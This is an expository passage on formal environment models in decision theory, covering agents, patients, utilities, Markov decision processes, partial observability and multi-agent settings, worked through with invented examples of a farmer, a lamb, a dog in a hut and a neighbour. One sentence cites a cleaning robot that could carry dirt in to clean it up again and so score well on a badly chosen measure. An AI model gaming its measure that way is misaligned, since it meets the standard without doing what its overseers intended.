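# Agents, patients and environments as formal objects

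## What an environment model contains

An environment model is a formal description of a world, usually a very small one. It contains the states the world can be in, a rule that takes one state to the next, agents who make choices, and patients, in the ethical sense of the word, who fare better or worse as a result. A full model also ranks the possible courses of events numerically, so that anyone who accepts the model can calculate which way of acting is best. Such models belong to decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, and are also used by economists, engineers and AI researchers.

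A simple example with invented figures contains most of an environment model. A newborn lamb has to spend two nights in a shed with a stove, which the farmer either lights or leaves unlit each evening. The shed is cold before her first decision. If she lights the stove, the shed is warm that night with probability 0.9; otherwise the stove goes out and the shed is cold. If she leaves it unlit, a shed that was warm the night before stays warm with probability 0.5, and a shed that was cold stays cold.

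### Five mathematical terms

A function is a rule that gives exactly one output for each input, as a price list gives one price for each item. A probability distribution divides a total of 1 among the possible outcomes. With the stove lit, for example, a warm night has probability 0.9 and a cold one 0.1. The expected value of a quantity is its average, with each possible value weighted by its probability. A ticket that pays $10 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise has an expected value of $2, even though $2 is not a possible payout.

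A preference relation ranks options by whether one is at least as good as another. For example, a farmer might rank a warm night with a fire above a cold night without one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* uses "at least as good as" to define two other relations. One option is strictly better than another if it is at least as good and the reverse does not hold, and two options are equally good if each is at least as good as the other.

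A lottery is any probability distribution over outcomes. In an environment model the outcomes are whole courses of events, so lighting the stove on both evenings is a lottery that gives some probability to two warm nights, some to one warm night and a little to none.

### How the parts fit together

The environment consists of the states, the starting state and the transition rule, which together make up everything in the model except the agent's choices. A state is a full description, within the model, of how things stand at one time. The transition rule is a function that takes the present state and the actions taken and gives the next state, or the probabilities of next states. An agent is a part of the model that selects actions. In a model of a farmer heating a shed, for example, the two states are warm and cold, and the farmer is an agent who chooses each evening whether to light the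 stove.

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Russell and Norvig (1995) write the process as a short computer program. The program gives each agent a percept, which is whatever its senses deliver, and collects an action from each. An update function then takes the current state and the actions and returns the next state, and the cycle repeats until some stopping condition holds. The update function also includes weather and other processes that nobody chooses. Some textbooks instead describe these processes as an agent, which leaves the arithmetic unchanged. In *Multiagent Framework*, this agent is "nature", which has no preferences and acts, perhaps at random.

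As the cycle runs, it produces a history, which is the sequence of states and actions from the start. One history of the shed is cold, light, warm, leave, cold. Ten histories are possible over two nights. If the first night is warm, the second can go four ways, because the farmer may light the stove or not and the shed may be warm or cold in either case. If the first night is cold, the second can go only three ways, because a cold shed stays cold when the stove is unlit. The first night can be warm in one way, with the stove lit, and cold in two, with the stove lit or unlit, so the total is 4 + 3 + 3 = 10.

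A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action after each history she may face. "Light the stove the first evening, and the second evening only if the night was cold" is a policy. The farmer's interaction history, the sequence of her own actions and observations, may leave out much of the state. If she never looks into the shed, she can't find out whether the night was cold, so she can't follow this policy.

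The farmer's policy and the environment together determine a lottery over histories. Under the policy just described, the first night is warm with probability 0.9. She then leaves the stove unlit, and the second night is equally likely to be warm or cold, so each of these two histories has probability 0.45. If the first night is cold, which has probability 0.1, she lights the stove again and the second night is warm with probability 0.9. The history with a cold night and then a warm one therefore has probability 0.09, and the history with two cold nights has probability 0.01.

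A utility function assigns each history a number for how good it is, so that ranking lotteries by their expected utility matches the preferences. Suppose two warm nights are worth 10 to the lamb, one warm night 8 and none 0, because a lamb can get through one cold night but probably not two. Suppose also that the farmer cares about both the lamb and her firewood, and that her utility is the lamb's minus 2 for each fire she lights. Four policies compare as follows.

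| Policy | Two warm nights | One warm night | No warm night | Expected utility, lamb | Expected utility, farmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light both evenings | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 9.54 | 5.54 |
| Light the first evening, and the second only after a cold night | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 8.82 | 6.62 |
| Light the first evening only | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 8.10 | 6.10 |
| Never light | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

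Each column of utilities ranks the policies from one point of view, so utilities can be compared only within a column. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that utilities based on different individuals' preferences have no common unit. Without further assumptions, the 8.82 and the 6.62 therefore do not show that the lamb does better than the farmer.

The model needs numbers as well as a ranking of histories because, under uncertainty, the best choice depends on how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking doesn't record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. She most prefers to be dry with her hands free, then dry but carrying an umbrella, then wet. If these outcomes have utilities of 10,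 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so she should take it. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so she should leave it.

### What an agent does, what it aims at, and what is good for a patient

The table shows a difference between the farmer's aims and what is best for the lamb, which people often confuse. Her aims favour the second policy, while the lamb would do best under the first. They differ because her utility function includes firewood as well as the lamb's welfare, even though the lamb's welfare counts at full weight.

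Agents with different aims can behave in the same way. Suppose a second farmer lights the stove both evenings because she is drying onions in the shed and has forgotten about the lamb, while a third lights it both evenings for the lamb's sake. Their policies are the same, so the lottery over histories is the same and the lamb fares equally well with either of them. An observer who saw only the fires could not tell which farmer was trying to help the lamb.

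An agent may have no internal goal. Russell and Norvig treat the square-root function of a pocket calculator as a simple agent. It takes keystrokes and returns a number without any representation of what counts as doing this well. For them, a goal describes the standard by which outside observers judge the agent. They favor judging from outside because some agents cannot report how well they have done and others would deceive themselves. They also warn that an agent can meet a badly chosen standard without doing what was intended. If a cleaning robot is judged by the amount of dirt it removes, a clever robot can carry dirt in and clean it up again.

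Many economists have deliberately linked choice, preference and welfare, because choices are easy to observe and the link makes welfare measurable. But people choose for reasons that have little to do with their own welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, following the economist Amartya Sen, states that people's preferences also cover other people, social justice and the traditions they feel bound to, all of which influence their choices. A notion of preference broad enough to explain choice is therefore too broad to measure the chooser's own welfare. For example, a farmer who sits up all night beside the stove may be doing what she prefers even though it leaves her much worse off.

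The lamb, by contrast, selects no actions in the model and very likely has no preferences among histories, but some histories are better for it than others. The formalism can express this without assuming that the lamb compares them, since, according to the same entry, the logic of "better than" works equally well when the ranking matches nobody's wishes. The numbers in the lamb's column are the modeller's judgement of what is good for a lamb, and a reader may dispute that judgement.

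### Where the parts come from

Utility functions over lotteries go back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in 1944 that a person whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. Earlier economists had mostly thought of utility as an amount of pleasure, whereas the new theory derived it from preferences. The treatment of successive decisions comes from the mathematician Richard Bellman. According to the excerpts from his autobiography that Dreyfus selected, he took up "multistage decision processes" after a colleague at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, suggested them in 1949. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, described a system by its state, treated each decision as a transformation of that state, and called a sequence of decisions a policy. AI textbooks such as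 Russell and Norvig's describe an agent and an environment that exchange actions and percepts. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) still uses this picture, defining both agent and environment as functions of the history of observations and actions. The pairing of agents with patients comes from ethics. Haksar (1998), in *Moral agents*, calls patients "moral recipients", who are owed consideration for their own sakes, and contrasts them with moral agents, who are accountable for their conduct. An agent in an environment model need not be accountable, so even a calculator qualifies.

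### Uses, and the order of the choices

People build these models for several purposes. Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* notes that economists use expected utility to explain, predict and prescribe choices under risk. These purposes call for different tests. Expected utility theory mispredicts many real choices, but a model that predicts people's behaviour badly may still be right about what they ought to do. A prescriptive model also doesn't require people to do calculations. Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* presents maximising expected utility as a way to assess decisions, however the agent reached them. Bellman had planning in mind, and listed production lines, the replacement of factory machinery and department store inventories among the applications. Russell and Norvig use simulated environments to test agent programs. A model that includes patients also lets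 a reader judge a policy by its effects on those who had no part in choosing it.

Whatever the purpose, the builder faces much the same choices, and each supplies material for the next:

1. What a state includes, which state comes first, and how many steps the model runs. The shed's two states do not record whether the lamb is alive, so a builder who wants to follow it into the spring has to add that.
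2. The transition rule, for every state and every action.
3. Which parts of the world are agents, what each can do in each state, and what each observes. This often sends the builder back to the transition rule, which has to cover any new actions.
4. Who is a patient. The lamb is one; the farmer, who loses sleep over it, is probably another.
5. How the histories rank, and from whose point of view.
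6. Which utility function, if any, represents that ranking and the ranking of lotteries that goes with it.
7. Whether a history's utility is a sum of rewards, which are numbers attached to its single steps. The lamb's is not a sum of fixed amounts per warm night: one warm night is worth 8 and a second adds only 2.
8. Whether the finished utility function rules anything out. A function that gave all ten histories of the shed the same number would be perfectly well defined, and every policy would be as good as every other.

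## Choosing the states and the transition rule

A builder has to decide what a state includes before writing the transition rule, because the rule can use only what the states contain. The lamb's shed needed just two states, since the farmer could light as many fires as she liked. In a hut with a single match, two states are not enough, because the state must also record whether the match has been used.

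### A dog, a hut and one match

A dog spends two nights in a hut with a stove. The hut is cold at the start, and the dog's keeper has one match. Before each night she either waits or, if she still has the match, lights the stove, which uses up the match. A cold hut becomes warm with probability 0.9 if she lights the stove, and with probability 0.3 if she waits, since the weather may turn mild. A warm hut stays warm whatever she does. She looks into the hut after each night, so she always knows whether it is warm. As before, the figures are invented.

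A state consists of the temperature and the number of matches left, which makes four states. The model starts in (cold, 1) and runs for two steps. This is the whole transition rule:

| Present state | Action | Next state, with its probability |
|---|---|---|
| cold, 1 match | wait | warm, 1 match: 0.3; cold, 1 match: 0.7 |
| cold, 1 match | light | warm, no match: 0.9; cold, no match: 0.1 |
| cold, no match | wait | warm, no match: 0.3; cold, no match: 0.7 |
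| warm, 1 match | wait | warm, 1 match: 1 |
| warm, 1 match | light | warm, no match: 1 |
| warm, no match | wait | warm, no match: 1 |

The probability of a history under a policy is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If the keeper lights the stove at once, the first night is warm with probability 0.9 and the second is then also warm, so (warm, warm) has probability 0.9. If the first night is cold, which has probability 0.1, she has no match and can only wait. The second night is then warm with probability 0.3, so (cold, warm) has probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 and (cold, cold) has probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07.

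If she waits first, both nights are warm with probability 0.30. With probability 0.7, the first night is cold and she still has the match. If she then lights the stove, the probability is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 for (cold, warm) and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for (cold, cold). If she never lights it, these probabilities are 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

| Policy | (warm, warm) | (cold, warm) | (cold, cold) |
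|---|---|---|---|
| Light at once | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Wait, then light if still cold | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Never light | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

The chance of two cold nights is the same whether the keeper tries to light the stove at once or waits first. The dog is cold on both nights only if the lighting fails and the wait brings no mild weather, and the probability of both happening doesn't depend on their order. Trying at once is much more likely to give the dog two warm nights, but if the keeper waits first, she still has her match in the 30% of cases where the weather turns mild.

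### Leaving out the match

If the hut's only states are cold and warm, no single number is right for the probability that a cold hut becomes warm when the keeper tries to light the stove, because it can depend on what happened the evening before. The probability is 0.9 on the first evening, and still 0.9 on the second if the keeper waited on the first. But if she lit the stove on the first evening and it went out, she has no match left, so trying to light it achieves no more than waiting and the probability is 0.3.

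If the builder writes 0.9 regardless, the model implies that a keeper who tries on both evenings leaves the dog cold on both nights with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, when the true probability is 0.07.

Records of real nights don't solve the problem. Suppose a keeper tries to light the stove on the first evening half the time, and always tries on the second evening if the hut is still cold. She reaches a cold second evening without a match with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and with a match with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Her attempts on cold second evenings succeed in (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.35 × 0.9) / 0.40 = 82.5% of cases. A keeper who always tries on the first evening would succeed in 30% of cases. Each figure depends on the keeper's habits as well as on the hut, so it doesn't reliably predict what would happen under a different policy.

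The general test is to take two histories that end in the same state and compare what the same action would lead to after each. If the probabilities differ, the state leaves out something that matters. If they never differ, the model has the Markov property, which means that the present state and action fix the probabilities of what comes next and the earlier past adds nothing. In symbols:

P(next state | present state, action, everything earlier) = P(next state | present state, action)

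The two-state and four-state models describe the same hut, but only the four-state model has the Markov property. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) point out in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* that the property belongs to a particular model and not to the system itself. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter on reinforcement learning (the study of how agents can learn from rewards), also treats the property as a requirement on the state, which must include every aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future.

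A state that fails the test can usually be enlarged until it passes. Boutilier and colleagues note that if what happens next depends on no more than some fixed number of previous states, a builder can always convert the model into a larger one with the Markov property. For two nights in the hut, adding the previous evening's action to the state would be enough. For a month it would not, because a match struck on the first evening is still gone on the thirtieth. A record of the keeper's actions on all thirty evenings would be enough, but there are 2³⁰ possible records, more than a billion. The state can instead include just the number of matches left, which is either 0 or 1.

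The date can matter in the same way. The hut's rule is the same on both nights, which makes the model "stationary". If the forecast were for a much harder frost on the second night, the builder could write a separate rule for each night or add the number of the night to the state.

### Rules that take the whole past

A builder can also leave the states as they are and let the transition rule depend on the whole history. Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge (2003) define environments this way in *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents*, where they call a history a run. Their transition rule takes a run and a further action and gives the set of states that may come next. If the set is empty, the agent can't take that action, and if it is empty for every action, the run is over.

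For the hut, this rule needs only the states cold and warm, because the run already shows whether the keeper has used her match. After the run "cold, light, cold", the set for lighting is empty and the set for waiting contains both cold and warm.

This definition differs from the table for the hut in two ways, and a builder can adopt either without the other. One difference is that the rule gives a set of possible states without probabilities. Russell and Norvig use "stochastic" only for environments whose uncertainty is expressed in probabilities. A set is easier to justify when nobody has good figures, and it is enough for a designer who wants a guarantee that a task will succeed. For the hut, though, a set leaves out too much. After a cold night, the next may be cold or warm whether the keeper lights the stove or waits, so the two actions look equally good and no policy guarantees the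 dog even one warm night.

The other departure, letting the next state depend on the whole run, can make a model much harder to solve. Laurence and colleagues report earlier results on deciding whether any agent can be sure of reaching one of a set of goal states within a given number of steps. When the next state depends only on the present state and action, a computer can decide this in time that grows moderately with the size of the problem. When it depends on the whole run, the problem is NP-complete if each action has a single result, and PSPACE-complete if an action may have several. Nobody has a fast general method for either kind of problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

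Moving the past into the state helps a builder only when the past has a short summary, like the number of matches. The paper gives an example with six states and four actions in which the agent may not perform the same action twice. Each state would have to include the set of actions already taken. Four actions make 16 such sets, so there could be as many as 96 states. With thirty actions there would be more than a billion sets.

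### Where to put the chance

With its four states, the hut is a Markov decision process, the most widely used model of this type. Such a process has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over next states that satisfies the Markov property. The usual definition also attaches a reward to each step, but the hut has no rewards yet.

A designer can assign probabilities to whole environments instead of to transitions. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define an environment as a set of states with an initial state, a transition function and a "perceptual filter", which gives the agent's percept in each state. The transition function is deterministic, giving exactly one next state for each state and action. A designer who is uncertain assigns a probability to each of many environments and judges an agent by its average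 performance across them.

To put the hut in this form, suppose there are three kinds of night. A cold hut becomes warm on a mild night whatever the keeper does, becomes warm on a frosty night only if she lights the stove, and stays cold on a bitter night. If these kinds have probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, waiting warms the hut with probability 0.3 and lighting the stove warms it with probability 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, as before. Two nights of three possible kinds make nine environments, each deterministic. The state now has to include whether it is the first or second night, because the transition function takes only the state and the action, and the two nights may be of different kinds. If the keeper lights the stove at once, the dog has two cold nights when the first is bitter and the second is not mild, which has probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07.

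The two forms agree on the probability of every history, so we can choose whichever is more convenient. Separate environments make it easy to see how two policies would have done in the same weather. Russell and Subramanian chose determinism to keep the exposition simple, and note that none of their results depends on it significantly. But if the dog stays for a month, the number of environments grows from nine to 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, while the table for the Markov decision process still has six rows.

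The table combines the weather with the keeper's action, and the three kinds of night also separate these. Boutilier and colleagues use the term "exogenous event" for anything outside the agent's control that changes the state. They describe models that list these events separately and models that fold them into the probabilities for each action. Only the combined effect matters for choosing an action. Listing events separately is often more natural, but the builder then needs a rule for combining them. In the paper's main example, a robot goes to collect mail, and new mail may arrive in the same time step. Whether the robot leaves with the mail depends on which happened first, and the builder has to decide this even though the model's time steps are too coarse to show the order.

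### What the agent observes

The keeper sees the whole state, but many agents see only part of theirs. Their environment is partially observable, and the builder has to specify what the agent perceives in each state. Russell and Subramanian's definition uses a perceptual filter for this. If the keeper stayed at home and saw only her matchbox, for example, the filter would give the same percept for (cold, 1) and (warm, 1).

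Real sensors make mistakes, unlike a filter of this kind, so Boutilier and colleagues give each observation a probability, which may depend on the action and on the states before and after it. When their robot checks the mailbox from inside the mailroom, its sensor reports mail with probability 0.92 if there is some and 0.05 if there is none.

When part of the state is hidden, such as whether the dog is cold in its hut, two histories need to be distinguished. The agent's choices can depend only on its interaction history, which *Agents and Environments*, a section of an AI textbook, calls the agent's history. But Boutilier and colleagues generally judge an agent's performance by the sequence of states and actions, including states the agent never saw.

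A keeper who observes nothing has to fix her actions in advance. She might decide to wait on the first evening and light the stove on the second, whether or not the hut is cold. The probabilities for the dog's two nights are then 0.30, 0.63 and 0.07, the same as when she looks in and lights the stove only if the hut is cold, because lighting the stove in a warm hut changes nothing for the dog. The only benefit of looking in under this policy is that it saves the match with probability 0.3.

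An agent that can observe the state only partially can work out how likely each state is. *Making Complex Decisions*, another AI textbook chapter, calls this probability distribution over states a belief state and gives a method for updating it after each action and observation. The agent first applies the transition rule to its old probabilities. It then multiplies each state's new probability by the probability of the observation in that state, and scales the results so that they add up to 1.

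Suppose the keeper never goes to the hut but can hear the dog, which barks on a cold night with probability 0.8 and on a warm one with probability 0.2. She waits on the first evening, so before listening she gives a warm hut probability 0.3. If the dog is quiet, she multiplies the prior probability of each state by the probability of silence in that state, which gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for warm and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for cold. The probability that the hut is warm rises to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. If the dog barks, the products are 0.06 for warm and 0.56 for cold, and the probability falls to about 0.10.

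The belief state summarises the interaction history as the number of matches summarises the keeper's past actions. It contains everything in that history that is relevant to what comes next, so the best action depends on it alone, and a partially observable problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are belief states. However, there are infinitely many belief states, since a probability can take any value between 0 and 1. The same chapter gives an example with only two states, two actions and two possible observations, where there are 2²⁵⁵ different plans for eight steps. All but 144 of these can be discarded, because other plans do at least as well whatever the belief state. Even so, finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard in general, and according to the chapter, problems with a few dozen states are often infeasible to solve exactly. Approximate methods, such as looking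 only a few steps ahead, can handle larger problems.

### Environments without states

If an agent can act only on its interaction history, the definition of an environment may not need states, and much recent work on reinforcement learning leaves them out. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) starts with a set of actions and a set of observations. It defines an environment as a function that takes the interaction history and the next action and gives a probability for each possible observation. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) uses the same definition and treats environments with states as an interesting special case.

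The main attraction is that the designer doesn't have to describe the environment's inner workings. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) explains that these can be arbitrarily complex, since a designer need only consider how the next observation depends on the past. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) describes agents whose actions are keystrokes and mouse clicks and whose observations are the pixels on a monitor. Nobody could list the states of everything that affects those pixels. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) give the example of a person chatting with a language model. The model's messages are the actions and the person's are the observations, and what the person writes next may depend on the whole conversation. Describing this environment in terms of states would require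 a theory of the person's mind.

This generality makes the definition hard to use. With two actions and two observations, there are 4⁹ × 2 = 524,288 combinations of history and action on the tenth step alone, and each may need its own probabilities. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that in the general problem no summary of the past is simpler than the history itself. No history occurs twice in a single run, so an agent has no repeated cases to learn from unless the environment has further structure. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) acknowledges this objection but argues that, ideally, a theory should restrict only the exchange of actions and observations.

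In practice, states tend to reappear as groups of histories. The same paper describes an agent's representation of the state as a way of dividing histories into a finite number of groups, so that a policy can treat all the histories in a group alike. After one night in the hut there are four possible histories, because the keeper waited or lit the stove and the hut is cold or warm. The two that end in a cold hut need separate groups, since the keeper has a match after only one of them. The two that end in a warm hut can share a group if only the temperature matters, because the hut will stay warm in either case. Three groups would therefore be enough to predict the dog's nights. The table includes a fourth state so that the final state also shows how many matches are left.

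A definition without states has a more serious drawback for a model that includes patients, because it can't represent welfare that depends on something the agent can't see. For the keeper who sees only her matchbox, observations have the same probabilities in her hut as in one where the stove almost never works. The two huts are therefore the same environment under this definition, although the dog is probably warm in hers and probably cold in the other. The builder could add the temperature to the observations, but then the keeper would know it and could follow policies that aren't open to her now.

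The definition also treats the agent and the environment as the same type of object, so nothing in the mathematics shows which of the two is making choices. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) remarks that swapping the actions and the observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

### How much detail to include

A Markov decision process is a sensible starting point for most small models with patients, with an observation rule added if the agent can't see everything. The builder must also decide how finely to describe the world. Boutilier and colleagues explain that a more detailed description of the state often improves predictions but also increases the number of states, which can make decisions require more computation.

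The number of states grows quickly because the possibilities multiply. The office robot in their paper can be in five locations, the laboratory can have five degrees of tidiness, and there are four yes-or-no features, such as whether the robot is carrying coffee. Together these make 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states, so a full table of probabilities for a single action has 400 × 400 = 160,000 entries. One more yes-or-no feature would double the number of states and quadruple the size of the table. Much of the paper is about avoiding writing out such tables by using the fact that most actions affect only a few features. For example, moving down a corridor doesn't change how tidy the laboratory is.

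The alternative is to leave things out of the state and accept that the Markov property holds only roughly. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* does this with a can-collecting robot whose battery is either high or low. If the robot searches for cans when the battery is low, the battery runs out with a fixed probability. A real battery that has been low for three searches is nearer to empty than one that has just become low, so the true probability depends on history that the two-level state leaves out. This may do no harm if the robot usually recharges soon after the battery becomes low. If it often keeps searching, the model will understate the risk of running out after several searches, and a third battery level would be worth adding. The chapter describes such choices as "at present more art than science".

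The hut model also leaves out much else, including the exact temperature, the heat that stays in the stove and the dog's health. A builder can decide about each by considering what would change if it were included. Heat left in the stove belongs in the state if it affects the chance of a warm second night, because without it the transition rule is wrong, as it was without the match. The dog's health may have no effect on the temperature, so the Markov property gives no reason to include it. It still belongs in the state if a cold night might make the dog ill and the illness matters when comparing policies. Without it, two histories that differ only in whether the dog falls ill are the same in the model, so no utility function can give them different numbers. Adding health as "well" or "ill" would double the four states to eight, and the builder would need probabilities for falling ill and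 for recovering.

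## Deciding what is an agent and what it can do

The transition rule for the hut has rows for waiting and for lighting the stove, so the builder has already assumed that the keeper can do both. To complete the keeper's part of the model, the builder also has to specify which actions she can take in each state and how her choice may depend on what she has seen.

### Policies and programs

Russell and Subramanian describe an agent's policy with an agent function, which takes the sequence of percepts so far and gives a single action. The keeper's percept each evening is either "cold" or "warm", and on the first evening it is always "cold". If her policy is to wait on the first evening and light the stove on the second only if the hut is still cold, her agent function has three entries: after (cold) she waits, after (cold, cold) she lights the stove, and after (cold, warm) she waits again.

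These entries leave out her own past actions, but she can work out each one from the percepts that came before it, because an agent function never chooses at random. A keeper who chose her action by tossing a coin on the first evening would also have to remember what she did.

With two possible actions for each of three entries, there are 2³ = 8 agent functions. For thirty nights the list would need 2³⁰ − 1 entries, more than a billion and too many to write out. A program can produce the same actions in a few lines. Russell and Subramanian's agent program takes only the latest percept, but it also has an internal state that it updates at each step. The keeper's internal state could be the number of matches left, and her program could be "if the hut is cold and I have a match, light the stove and subtract one". Another program might store every percept and search them all each evening. If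 the two programs always produce the same actions, they implement the same agent function, and the dog fares equally well under either.

The choice of program matters when time passes while the agent computes. Russell and Subramanian call an agent function feasible for a particular machine only if some program on that machine produces every action on time. In their example, chess under tournament rules, a program that searched every line of play to the end would eventually find the best move, but it would run out of time first, so the agent function it implements is one that loses on time.

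They therefore compare an agent with the best program its machine could run, which they call bounded-optimal. In one example, an agent has three procedures for choosing an action, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and lead to actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds. Used alone, the slowest procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The five-second procedure is worth more, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, although its actions are worse on average.

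In most small models with patients, a policy is enough to describe the agent, because the time the agent spends deciding doesn't affect the patient. The keeper can think all afternoon without the dog getting colder. But a swimmer may drown while a lifeguard works out what to do, so a model of the lifeguard's choice should include the time she takes to make it.

### Available actions

Three of the keeper's eight agent functions are impossible for her to follow. They have her light the stove on the first evening and then again on the second, after at least one of the two possible percepts, although she has only one match. To exclude them, the builder can make the set of available actions depend on the state. If A(s) is the set of actions the agent can take in state s, then:

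A(cold, 1 match) = A(warm, 1 match) = {wait, light}

A(cold, no match) = A(warm, no match) = {wait}

Russell and Subramanian instead use one set of actions for all states. A builder can do the same for the hut by replacing "light" with "try to light", which the keeper can do in any state. When she has no match, trying to light has the same results as waiting. This version is better if the agent can't always tell which state it is in. If the available actions varied by state, a keeper who had forgotten whether she used her match could find out from the list of actions, without opening the matchbox.

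If the model includes an action that the agent can't take, the error can affect decisions made much earlier. In the hut example, the dog's chance of at least one warm night is the same whether the keeper lights the stove on the first evening or waits. But the two-state model leaves out the match, so it wrongly allows her to light the stove again on the second evening after lighting it on the first. This makes lighting it at once appear better than waiting.

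An action may also be physically possible but unavailable because the agent doesn't know how to do it. Suppose there are spare matches in a box with a three-digit combination lock. The keeper can dial any of 1,000 numbers, one of which opens it. If the builder lists "open the box" as an action, the best policy in the model may be one the keeper can't follow. Her available actions are dialing each of the 1,000 numbers, and as far as she knows, each has a 0.001 chance of being right.

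Leaving an action out can be just as harmful, and doing nothing is easy to forget. If the keeper could only light the stove, she would have to use her match on the first evening. The policy of waiting, which saves the match if the weather turns mild, would disappear from the model. On the second evening she would have no action available, and the transition rule would have no row for that night.

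Calculating how much difference she makes also requires the probabilities for waiting. The dog has two cold nights with probability 0.49 if she never lights the stove and 0.07 if she lights it at once, so lighting it at once reduces the probability by 0.42.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, assume that an agent acts at every step. They note that this rules out no cases, since one of the actions may be a "no-op" that does nothing. Russell and Subramanian's agent function can likewise give a null action while the agent is still thinking. In either case the builder has to work out what happens next, because the world may change while the agent does nothing, as the hut changes when the weather turns mild.

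### Several agents

Suppose a neighbour also visits the hut each evening, and either shuts the door or leaves it open. A joint action consists of one action from each agent, and the transition rule now takes the state and the joint action. On a cold evening when the keeper still has her match, the probability of a warm night might be:

| | Neighbour shuts the door | Neighbour leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
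| Keeper waits | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Keeper lights the stove | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Two agents that can each take two actions have four joint actions. Ten such agents would have 1,024, and the builder would need probabilities for each joint action in every state.

A builder interested only in the keeper's choices can make the neighbour's behaviour part of the transition rule. If the neighbour leaves the door open with probability 0.2, lighting the stove leads to a warm night with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, and waiting does so with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26. The model then has one agent again. The neighbour may still be a patient, because how the builder represents his actions does not affect whether things can go well or badly for him.

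Folding him in works only if the figure of 0.2 stays right whatever the keeper does and whatever she has seen. Suppose he is equally likely to be a careful man, who always shuts the door, or a careless one, who leaves it open with probability 0.4. The average is 0.2, but if the keeper finds the door open on the first evening, she knows he is careless, and the probability for the second evening rises to 0.4. If she finds it shut, the probability that he is careless falls from 0.5 to 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, and the probability of an open door on the second evening falls to 0.15. Lighting the stove on a cold second evening therefore works with probability 0.70 if she found the door open on the first evening and 0.825 if she found it shut, while the folded rule gives 0.80 in both cases.

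Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi make this criticism of folding and add that folding can reduce the value of what the agent observes. Their example is a game in which a player opens one of two doors. One hides a prize worth 10 and the other hides a tiger, which carries a penalty of 100. The player can also listen for growls, which carries a penalty of 1 and points to the wrong door 15% of the time. A lone player who hears two growls from the left can be about 97% sure that the tiger is there. If somebody else may have opened a door between the growls, the tiger may have moved, so the earlier growl is weaker evidence.

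Their solution, the interactive POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), adds a model of the other agent to the state. This model includes what the other agent has observed so far and a function from its observations to the probabilities of its actions. The keeper's state would then record whether the neighbour is careful or careless, and she would update her beliefs about him just as she does her beliefs about the hut.

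"Careful" and "careless" describe only fixed habits, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call such models subintentional. An intentional model gives the neighbour beliefs and preferences and assumes that he acts rationally on them, so it can predict what he would do in circumstances that have never arisen. If he cares about animals, for example, he will probably start shutting the door once he learns there is a dog inside. But he may also have beliefs about the keeper, including beliefs about her beliefs about him, and this nesting can continue without end. In general, a computer can then only approximate the best policy. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi make the problem manageable by stopping the nesting at a fixed depth.

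Game theorists more often look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies, one for each agent, such that no agent could do better by changing only its own. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi object that there may be several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them. An equilibrium also doesn't tell an agent what to do if the others depart from it. Their own method avoids both problems, but it's only as good as its model of the other agent. If all the agents have the same preferences, a planner can instead calculate the best joint policy and give each agent its part.

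The weather can replace the neighbour as the second agent. In the version of the hut with three kinds of night, this agent, called nature, chooses whether the night is mild, frosty or bitter. The joint action then determines the next state exactly, and all the randomness is in nature's policy rather than in the transition rule.

Nature has no preferences, so the builder gives it fixed probabilities instead of working out what it would choose. If the builder gave nature preferences opposed to the keeper's, it would make every night bitterly cold, and no policy would help the dog. That worst case predicts the weather poorly, though it may interest a designer who wants a guarantee.

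### What makes part of a system an agent

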